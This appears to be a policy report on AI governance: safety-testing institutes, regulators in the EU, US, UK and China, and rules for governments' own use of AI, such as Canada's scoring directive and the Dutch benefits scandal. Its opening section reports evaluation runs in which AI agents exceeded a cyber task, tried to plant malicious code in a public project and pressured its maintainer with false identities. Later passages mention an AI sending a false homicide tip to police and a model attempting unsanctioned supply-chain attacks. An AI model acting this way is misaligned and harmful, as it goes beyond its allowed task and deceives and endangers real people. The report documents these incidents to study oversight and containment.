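The institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. The investigation found no real-world harm, although the institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

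Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the evaluators had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the same behaviour appeared in some runs with correct instructions. The institute could not tell how far the agents thought they were still inside a fictional test.

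The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not broken out of anything. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In the risk management cycle, this was a failure of monitoring.

The activity began on July 25, so it went on for about three days before anyone noticed. The alarm came from the security team's general monitoring rather than from the people running the test, which is a good argument for giving an institute its own second line. The institute ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm, a much faster response than OpenAI's after the attack on Hugging Face.

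The institute has since begun to restrict internet access and build live monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also warned the people affected and planned an outside review by METR. It did more than the law required, but it chose its own reviewer, as AI companies usually do.

Other institutes could learn from Japan AISI's guidance, which starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and recommends more effort on detecting and containing them, alongside prevention. By December the US centre had published its own advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

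### The case for keeping testing apart from enforcement

Developers have good reason to be more open with an adviser than with an agency that could fine them. The institutes have better access than most outside auditors, because they get unreleased models and can switch off filters. A developer might give a regulator the same model but involve a lawyer, grant fewer permissions and explain as little as possible. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI called in June 2026 for the US centre to be strengthened. The company may value the tests, or it may prefer a strong adviser to a regulator, and either motive would help the centre get access.

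Another argument for institutes without regulatory powers is that scientists would rather do research than enforcement. The UK institute hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 other researchers within months of opening. But the US centre has no regulatory powers either, and it still has only about 30 staff. Money, political support and interesting models probably attract scientists more than not having to fine people.

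Separation can also keep findings technical. The Kimi K3 report gives success rates and their uncertainty, but no recommendation on whether Moonshot should publish the weights. If a score of 32% were enough to ban a model, Moonshot's lawyers would dispute the benchmark, and an evaluator with a borderline result would know how much money depended on it. An evaluator that only advises can more easily admit that a test was preliminary.

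### The case against

Many people doubt that testing without consequences counts as oversight. An article in Tech Policy Press makes this objection to US plans for reviewing models before release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that someone can see what an organisation does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. A testing institute does some of the first and perhaps a little of the second. Testing without the power to impose consequences is normal around the world. In a mapping of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that almost no evaluation body could act on its findings.

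An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access may also soften a report to make sure that it gets the next model. The UK institute tests Google DeepMind's models and has a research partnership with the company that includes shared data. Still, it has published findings unfavorable to its partners. In September 2026, it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

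The US centre is the best evidence against the design, because its lack of power over companies did not keep politics out. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. In June, the month of a presidential order on early access to models, officials limited what the centre could tell the public. CNN reports that staff could not attend meetings with other agencies.

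Despite the restrictions, the centre published the Kimi K3 report the following month and has continued to publish guidance. But by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. In 2024 the UK and US institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the 2026 assessments that NIST lists in its recent news are of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). The US government's assessments of the models Americans use every day may therefore stay private.

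In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. It also puts evaluators close to people who want US companies to win, and critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry.

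The UK's milder experience suggests that the design can work when ministers support it. But the UK institute is part of a ministry, so a future government could narrow its work much further than the renaming did.

Solving most of these problems does not require giving testers the power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot make rules or fine an airline. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings. The Department of Transportation must respond to the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. Congress made the board fully independent of the department in the 1970s, partly because the board sometimes has to criticise the department's work. An AI institute with similar rights could stay technical without depending on a developer's permission or a minister's goodwill. Developers would probably be less friendly to it, but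 they would also be less able to refuse its requests.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would put the US centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. But if it only confirmed the centre's voluntary role, developers would still decide which models the centre could test before release.

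## Regulators: a new agency, existing ones or a mix

Testing institutes depend on developers' cooperation, so a government that wants to demand access to a model, fine its developer or block a release needs a regulator with legal powers. The government can create an agency for AI alone, give existing regulators new duties, or set up a central body to coordinate them.

### Three designs

Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to decide on loans, a hospital uses the same model to decide which patients doctors see first, and a criminal uses it to look for flaws in the hospital's network.

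The strongest argument for a dedicated agency is that all three problems come from one product. The agency could examine the model once and order the developer to fix it, while a banking supervisor could only tell the bank to stop using it. Scherer and Tutt both proposed agencies of this kind. But the agency's staff might know little about credit or emergency medicine, and it would take a long time to set up. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) considered that delay a significant drawback for EU countries, which had to start applying the law soon. A dedicated agency would also deal mainly with a few very large companies, and probably hire from them, which makes regulatory capture easier.

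Existing regulators can start sooner because they already have inspectors, legal powers and knowledge of their industries. Banks have used machine learning for decades, as Novelli and colleagues point out, and banking authorities have significant experience testing those models. In their August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators' guidance on AI, even when informal, was often enforceable in practice. For example, a bank that ignores guidance from the United Arab Emirates' central bank risks its licence.

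A financial regulator has power only over the firms it supervises, and these do not include most model developers. Existing reporting rules also cover only the kinds of events that earlier lawmakers had in mind. Even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

A coordinating body makes the best use of scarce experts. Novelli and colleagues describe a "competence center" inside an existing authority, where lawyers and computer scientists would form teams for particular cases. A central body could also notice that a bank and a hospital had reported the same fault. Schwab and colleagues found no legal instrument in their sample that created a body to combine such reports. But a coordinator without powers of its own can only ask other regulators to act.

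| | Dedicated AI agency | Existing regulators | Central coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on models, weaker on particular industries | Strong on industries, weaker on models | Potentially both, if regulators share staff |
| Gaps and overlaps | Covers developers, but overlaps with sector regulators | May leave developers uncovered; several regulators may claim one system | Can spot gaps and overlaps, but may lack the power to fix them |
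| Speed | Slow to create, quick to act on a model | Quick to start, slow when a problem crosses sectors | Fairly quick to create, slower when it needs others to agree |
| Exposure to capture | High, because it regulates few companies | Spread out, but each regulator may be close to its own industry | Less exposed to companies, more exposed to politicians |

The designs are easier to combine than the table may suggest. A combined system needs one regulator with power over the developer and others that understand fields such as lending and hospital care. It is harder to settle which regulator decides when they disagree.

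### The European Union's mixed system

The EU combines all three designs. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them, and the AI Board helps the countries coordinate.

| Body | Members | Main job | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | European Commission staff | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Can investigate; the Commission can fine |
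| AI Board | One representative per member state | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission | Advisory |
| Market surveillance authorities | National regulators | Check AI systems on the market, such as hiring software | Can investigate, order withdrawal and fine |
| Notifying authorities | National officials | Approve the organisations that certify some high-risk systems | Can suspend or withdraw approval |

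Each country chooses its own authorities. For Germany, Novelli and colleagues favoured a competence centre, perhaps at the banking regulator or the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. In 2025, a draft law from the German government gave the main role to the network agency.

The AI Act gives the Commission strong powers over the developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises those powers. The office can demand documents and information, and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

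An early dispute may be about which models the strictest rules cover. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. Novelli and colleagues expected developers to contest these decisions, as Zalando and Amazon had done under the EU's law on online platforms. An appeal can correct a mistake, but a rich company can also use it to delay the stricter rules.

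Enforcement had not got far by late 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out the timetable. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. A later law, Regulation 2026/1744, revised the dates for several duties on high-risk systems. The Commission's power to fine model developers began only on August 2, 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December the fining power was four months old, probably too little time to finish a contested case. It is therefore hard to judge from the office's short record whether it will be strict.

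There are reasons to doubt that it will be. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which wants to promote Europe's AI industry. Novelli and colleagues preferred that the Commission share the work with agencies at arm's length from it.

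On paper, however, the EU goes further than any other jurisdiction in the mapping. It is the only one where a binding duty on model developers to report serious incidents is already in force. A 2026 amendment lets a defined group of providers report directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, which should remove one source of delay.

### The June order and an unpublished framework

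The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so officials have mostly adapted powers that Congress created for other purposes. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to advanced models. The order gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

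The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but the order's test might not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking yet could help someone make a biological weapon. The framework seems to use a different definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models, so a US model as capable as Kimi K3 would escape the review if its developer published the weights, even though the government cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them.

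Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) questioned how the government would enforce a voluntary process. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The question of sharing matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

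There is some reason to keep a test of cyberweapons secret, because an attacker could learn from the questions. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who must take the test and what happens afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both objected to the secrecy. Thierer feared an arbitrary and burdensome licensing system behind closed doors, according to another Fortune article (2026). Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

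### Export controls as an off switch

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the government showed that it could act without companies volunteering. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that told it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

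The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials require a single company to get an export licence immediately, without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Another rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

The law probably does not reach this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere. Users of Fable 5 also never receive its weights or source code. They send questions and get answers over the internet, much like using cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has classified as a service outside these controls. Officials had also previously decided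 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, which weakens one argument the department could make, that a foreign company could use the answers to train a copy. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the directive.

Anthropic and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A regulator with a proper procedure would have had to examine both accounts and give reasons for its decision.

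The government soon lifted the ban in stages. On June 26 Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press. The department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, some of the people best placed to use the model for protection.

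The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, but it also shows the danger of acting quickly without a standard. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export ban as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. Anthropic may have been careless, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the ban was a safety decision or a punishment. Political favouritism of this kind damages a regulator's independence as much as capture by industry does.

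Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should provide that protection by setting standards and a process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps since April amount to a licensing system in practice, regardless of what the June order says.

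### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a coordinating body for federal AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
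- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force's members have enough authority to settle disputes between departments, an authority many coordinating bodies lack. But none of them runs the government centre that tests models. The Force also has to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans, so it has the same conflict of interest as the centre. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump did not say at the launch what powers it would have.

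The Force has since behaved somewhat like a regulator. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites. The Force responded that reporting security incidents and repairing any harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). In December it agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the White House accord, but Stan notes that those promises are still voluntary.

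It is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. The Force could use its members' existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can sue a company that deceives consumers, so a false public claim about a safety audit might give it a case. This power would be much harder to use against a company that had made no public claims about safety.

### What a licensing agency would need

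Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would create a permanent Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, it would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits. A department would have more money and status than an office inside Commerce. However, the president can normally dismiss a department's head at any time, so the department would be less independent than a commission whose members serve fixed terms.

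A president probably could not create a general licensing agency without Congress. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims power over an issue of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. An old statute about exports or consumer protection is therefore a weak legal basis for requiring a license to sell an AI model.

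Ordinary procedure would also slow the agency down. It would usually have to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain its final choice, and companies could then challenge the rule in court. This can easily take longer than a developer needs to build a new model. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion to bypass this process. Congress could reduce the delay by setting the main standard itself and letting the agency issue short emergency orders, with a quick appeal to a judge.

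The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a less familiar obstacle. The government can't easily require permission before someone publishes something, and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the Supreme Court's rules for film censors, who must decide quickly and whose refusals a judge must be able to review promptly.

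The issue is most acute for open models because their developers publish the weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate these models. A future agency might therefore be able to control access to a closed model but not the publication of an equally dangerous open one.

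### California and New York

States have filled part of the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, gave new duties to existing bodies. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

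An emergency office is a reasonable place to send an urgent warning, but it has little experience judging whether a developer's tests were good. The fines are also small. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of revenue.

New York chose a model closer to a competence centre. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the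 office has no record yet. It can draw on the department's experience of supervising powerful companies, but it will have to recruit its own AI specialists.

Neither state requires developers to get a licence before they release a model. State regulators can learn about a problem and punish a company that hides it, but a developer that reports everything properly can generally still release its model.

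### The UK and China

The UK relies mainly on existing regulators. Schwab and colleagues counted 16 British documents with rules or advice on general-purpose AI, 12 of them non-binding or only loosely enforceable. The two binding ones, the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, impose no duties on developers of general-purpose models as such. A British regulator can therefore act against a website that spreads illegal AI images, but no British body can order a developer to delay a model because of bad test results.

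China also uses existing regulators but gives them much more power. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, leads the work, and in 2023 it and six other agencies issued binding rules for public generative AI services. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This lets officials stop a product before the public can use it, which the British and American governments cannot routinely do. But the regulator's experience is in censorship. The rules emphasize political content, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects could still help someone attack a network.

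### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to regulate models built by companies in other countries. Five researchers led by Schwab mapped the rules of the EU and 19 countries, including India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the UK. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, they searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI.

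The researchers looked for provisions on four subjects: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and reports of serious incidents. They recorded who had each duty and whether it was binding. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. AI tools helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The final set contained 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, of which 85 were binding.

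These documents named 144 bodies with some part in governing AI:

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Created specifically for AI | 31 |
| Older, with a formal AI mandate added later | 84 |
| Older, with work that affects AI but no formal mandate | 29 |

Close to four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they began working on AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Ministries and departments were the largest group, with 53, followed by 33 sector regulators.

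About 48% of all the bodies had enforcement powers, and most of those had been set up for purposes other than AI. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI had such powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that existed only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a safety institute or something similar. No safety institute had enforcement powers, although the AI Office comes close to being an exception because it both evaluates models and enforces the law.

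Jurisdictions with strong rules do not always cover the same models. South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample that chose to impose binding duties on model developers. South Korea's computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest rules but fall outside the Korean category.

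Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They excluded defence and national security, where some of the most important rules may be secret, and counted a body only if one of the documents they studied named it. Their definitions also draw on the EU's law, which makes it easier for the EU to look complete.

A count of legal texts also cannot show whether regulators do their jobs well. Governments may have set up few dedicated agencies because using existing bodies was cheaper or because nobody could agree on a new law, not necessarily because they tried dedicated agencies and found that they failed. The number of provisions does not measure strength either, because the researchers normally recorded each section of a document as one provision, whatever its importance.

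A country's laws can understate or overstate how much influence its regulators have over companies. The mapping recorded no binding law for Japan, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". They comply partly because they want government contracts. Elsewhere, a regulator may have the legal power to fine a developer but no engineer who can understand the developer's model. The mapping records that power but doesn't check whether the regulator has the staff or money to use it.

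## Bodies that manage a government's own use of AI

A regulator can fine a bank for misusing AI, but when a benefits office does the same, the offender and the enforcer belong to the same government. The people affected also usually can't take their claim anywhere else. Some governments have therefore written rules for their own departments. Like companies with review boards, these governments have to decide who scores a system's risk and who can refuse to launch it.

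### Canada's directive, step by step

Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, as Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019) announced. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive binds federal departments, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It covers software that makes decisions about people on its own or helps officials make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as decisions on benefit claims, permits and entry to the country.

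When the department starts to design a system, it first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The requirements in the table come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023. The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant.

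| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

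At every level, the department must test for bias, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, monitor results and offer people any available way to challenge a decision. Before launch, it must also complete the questionnaire again, to check that the answers describe the system it built, and publish the result. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for all these duties.

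The peer reviewer can be an expert from another public body, a university, a research group or a contractor. Under Government of Canada guidance from January 2025, reviewers examine the questionnaire and its supporting documents as well as the technology. This is useful because departments score themselves. But the department picks the reviewer, may publish a summary instead of the whole review, and doesn't have to take the advice.

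### A benefits system in numbers

Suppose a department builds a model to recommend which disability payments to stop. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. In the table below, the maximum scores are official, and the scores in the last column are invented for this example.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
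|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The system scores 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. A human must therefore make every final decision, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

The mitigation answers, worth up to 77 points, can change this by giving credit for measures such as consulting the people affected, keeping audit trails and protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 62 of those points (80%) can take 15% off a system's risk score. The benefits system stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the model could then stop payments with no human involved and no approval from the deputy head. Any system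 with a raw score from 87 to 99 could drop from Level III to Level II in the same way.

Rewarding departments for good safeguards is reasonable, but a disabled person who wrongly loses their income is equally badly off whether the department scored 61 points or 62. A safer rule would let good safeguards reduce some of the other requirements but never remove the requirement that a human make the decision.

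Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. If the department had bought its model and couldn't answer questions worth six points about the vendor's algorithm, its raw score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the system would drop to Level II without any mitigation. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would encourage departments to get the information from the vendor before signing a contract.

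The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for managing Employment Insurance work. The tool's low score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire made it a Level I system, which needed no peer review. That may well be the right level, since officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But the directive did not require any outside expert to check the answers that produced the score.

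### Later amendments and the public register

The Secretariat amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. For example, the directive can now cover software that helps choose among applicants for civil service jobs.

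Five years after Canada's rules on automated decision-making took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was still looking for a good way to verify that departments followed them. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, from the review that led to the 2025 amendments, proposed that an assistant deputy minister sign a report on each system confirming that the system complied, and send it to the Secretariat.

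A draft from the same review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would also have departments record complaints and every time an official overrode the system. If the records show that officials reject a third of the system's recommendations, the system is probably poor, and if they show no rejections at all, officials may not be checking the recommendations.

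The final amendments of June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Departments had until June 24, 2026 to make older systems comply. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that helps governments with these assessments, says that deputy ministers must now approve Level II systems too. If so, a department gains less by scoring just below Level III. The guide adds that there is still no independent body to enforce the directive or verify departments' scores, and that the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decisions.

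In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments used 86% of them internally, mostly for efficiency. The entries described the technology but left out much of what a claimant would want to know, such as how much discretion officials had, what training they received and how uncertain the results were. The study relied on the entries and did not audit the systems. The government called the register an early version, assembled from existing records to gather feedback. The omissions still matter because a tool that only officials use can lead to someone losing a benefit.

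### Chief AI officers and waivers in the United States

The US government gave similar work to officials in each agency. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, told agencies in memorandum M-24-10 to appoint chief AI officers. The largest agencies also had to set up AI governance boards, chaired by the agency's second-in-command. If a system could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to follow minimum practices or stop using it.

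In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the replacement order focused on US leadership and removing barriers to AI development. That April, OMB replaced its memorandum with M-25-21, which kept the chief AI officers, the boards and many of the minimum practices.

| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
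| Checks before use | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation | Impact assessment with an independent review inside the agency, testing |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to look for it and reduce it | Civil rights are one part of the impact assessment |
| Choosing a human instead | An opt-out where practicable, for AI that affects rights | No general opt-out |
| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
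| Who can waive a practice | Chief AI officer | Chief AI officer |

To waive a practice, the chief AI officer must conclude in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days but does not need its permission. Some power of this kind is sensible, because an agency with a new tool for finding flood victims shouldn't have to finish a two-month trial while people are waiting to be rescued.

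The weakness is that the same officer is supposed to promote AI in the agency. This was already part of the job in 2024, and the White House emphasized it more in 2025, when it described the officers as advocates for AI. An officer who has spent a year persuading a department to adopt a system is a poor choice to decide whether that system can skip a test. The governance board could approve waivers instead, or the agency's inspector general could review them afterwards.

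Auditors have found problems with the more basic task of knowing what AI an agency has. In December 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their AI inventories. In July 2025 it reported that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, while uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. Officials told GAO they had trouble complying with federal policies and getting enough technical resources and money.

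These findings are discouraging because a board can't check a system that is missing from its list. But the two reports mostly cover inventories and growth. They don't show how many agencies carried out the minimum practices properly, or how often a chief AI officer stopped a system that a programme manager wanted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but was not shown why they had scored highly. The process therefore involved a human, as Canada requires at Level III, but the official had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

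Over more than a decade, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded the return of a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only one cause. The law was harsh, the authority's fraud teams were aggressive, and for years the courts upheld the repayment demands. The authority lacked effective oversight by someone who could make it stop. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in a memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. A better risk score would not have solved this, because Palmen had already found the wrongdoing. She needed a way to take her finding to someone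 outside the authority with the power to act.

In January 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority opened a department to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. The department gathers information about risks from different regulators and publishes regular reports. The Authority can impose penalties, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of benefit applicants' data. But the department mainly coordinates, so it depends on other regulators for much of the enforcement.

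The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, provided a more direct test in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms at public bodies and found that six did not meet basic requirements. The sample was small, and the auditors did not choose it to represent the whole government. But finding these failures more than a year after the government resigned is a good reason to let an outside auditor choose which systems to examine.

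### One national body for police AI?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) go further and argue for concentrating expertise in a single powerful body. They say the skills needed to evaluate general-purpose AI are too scarce to reproduce across police forces, vendors, advisory boards and isolated academic groups, and that most of these groups can't even scrutinise what vendors tell them.

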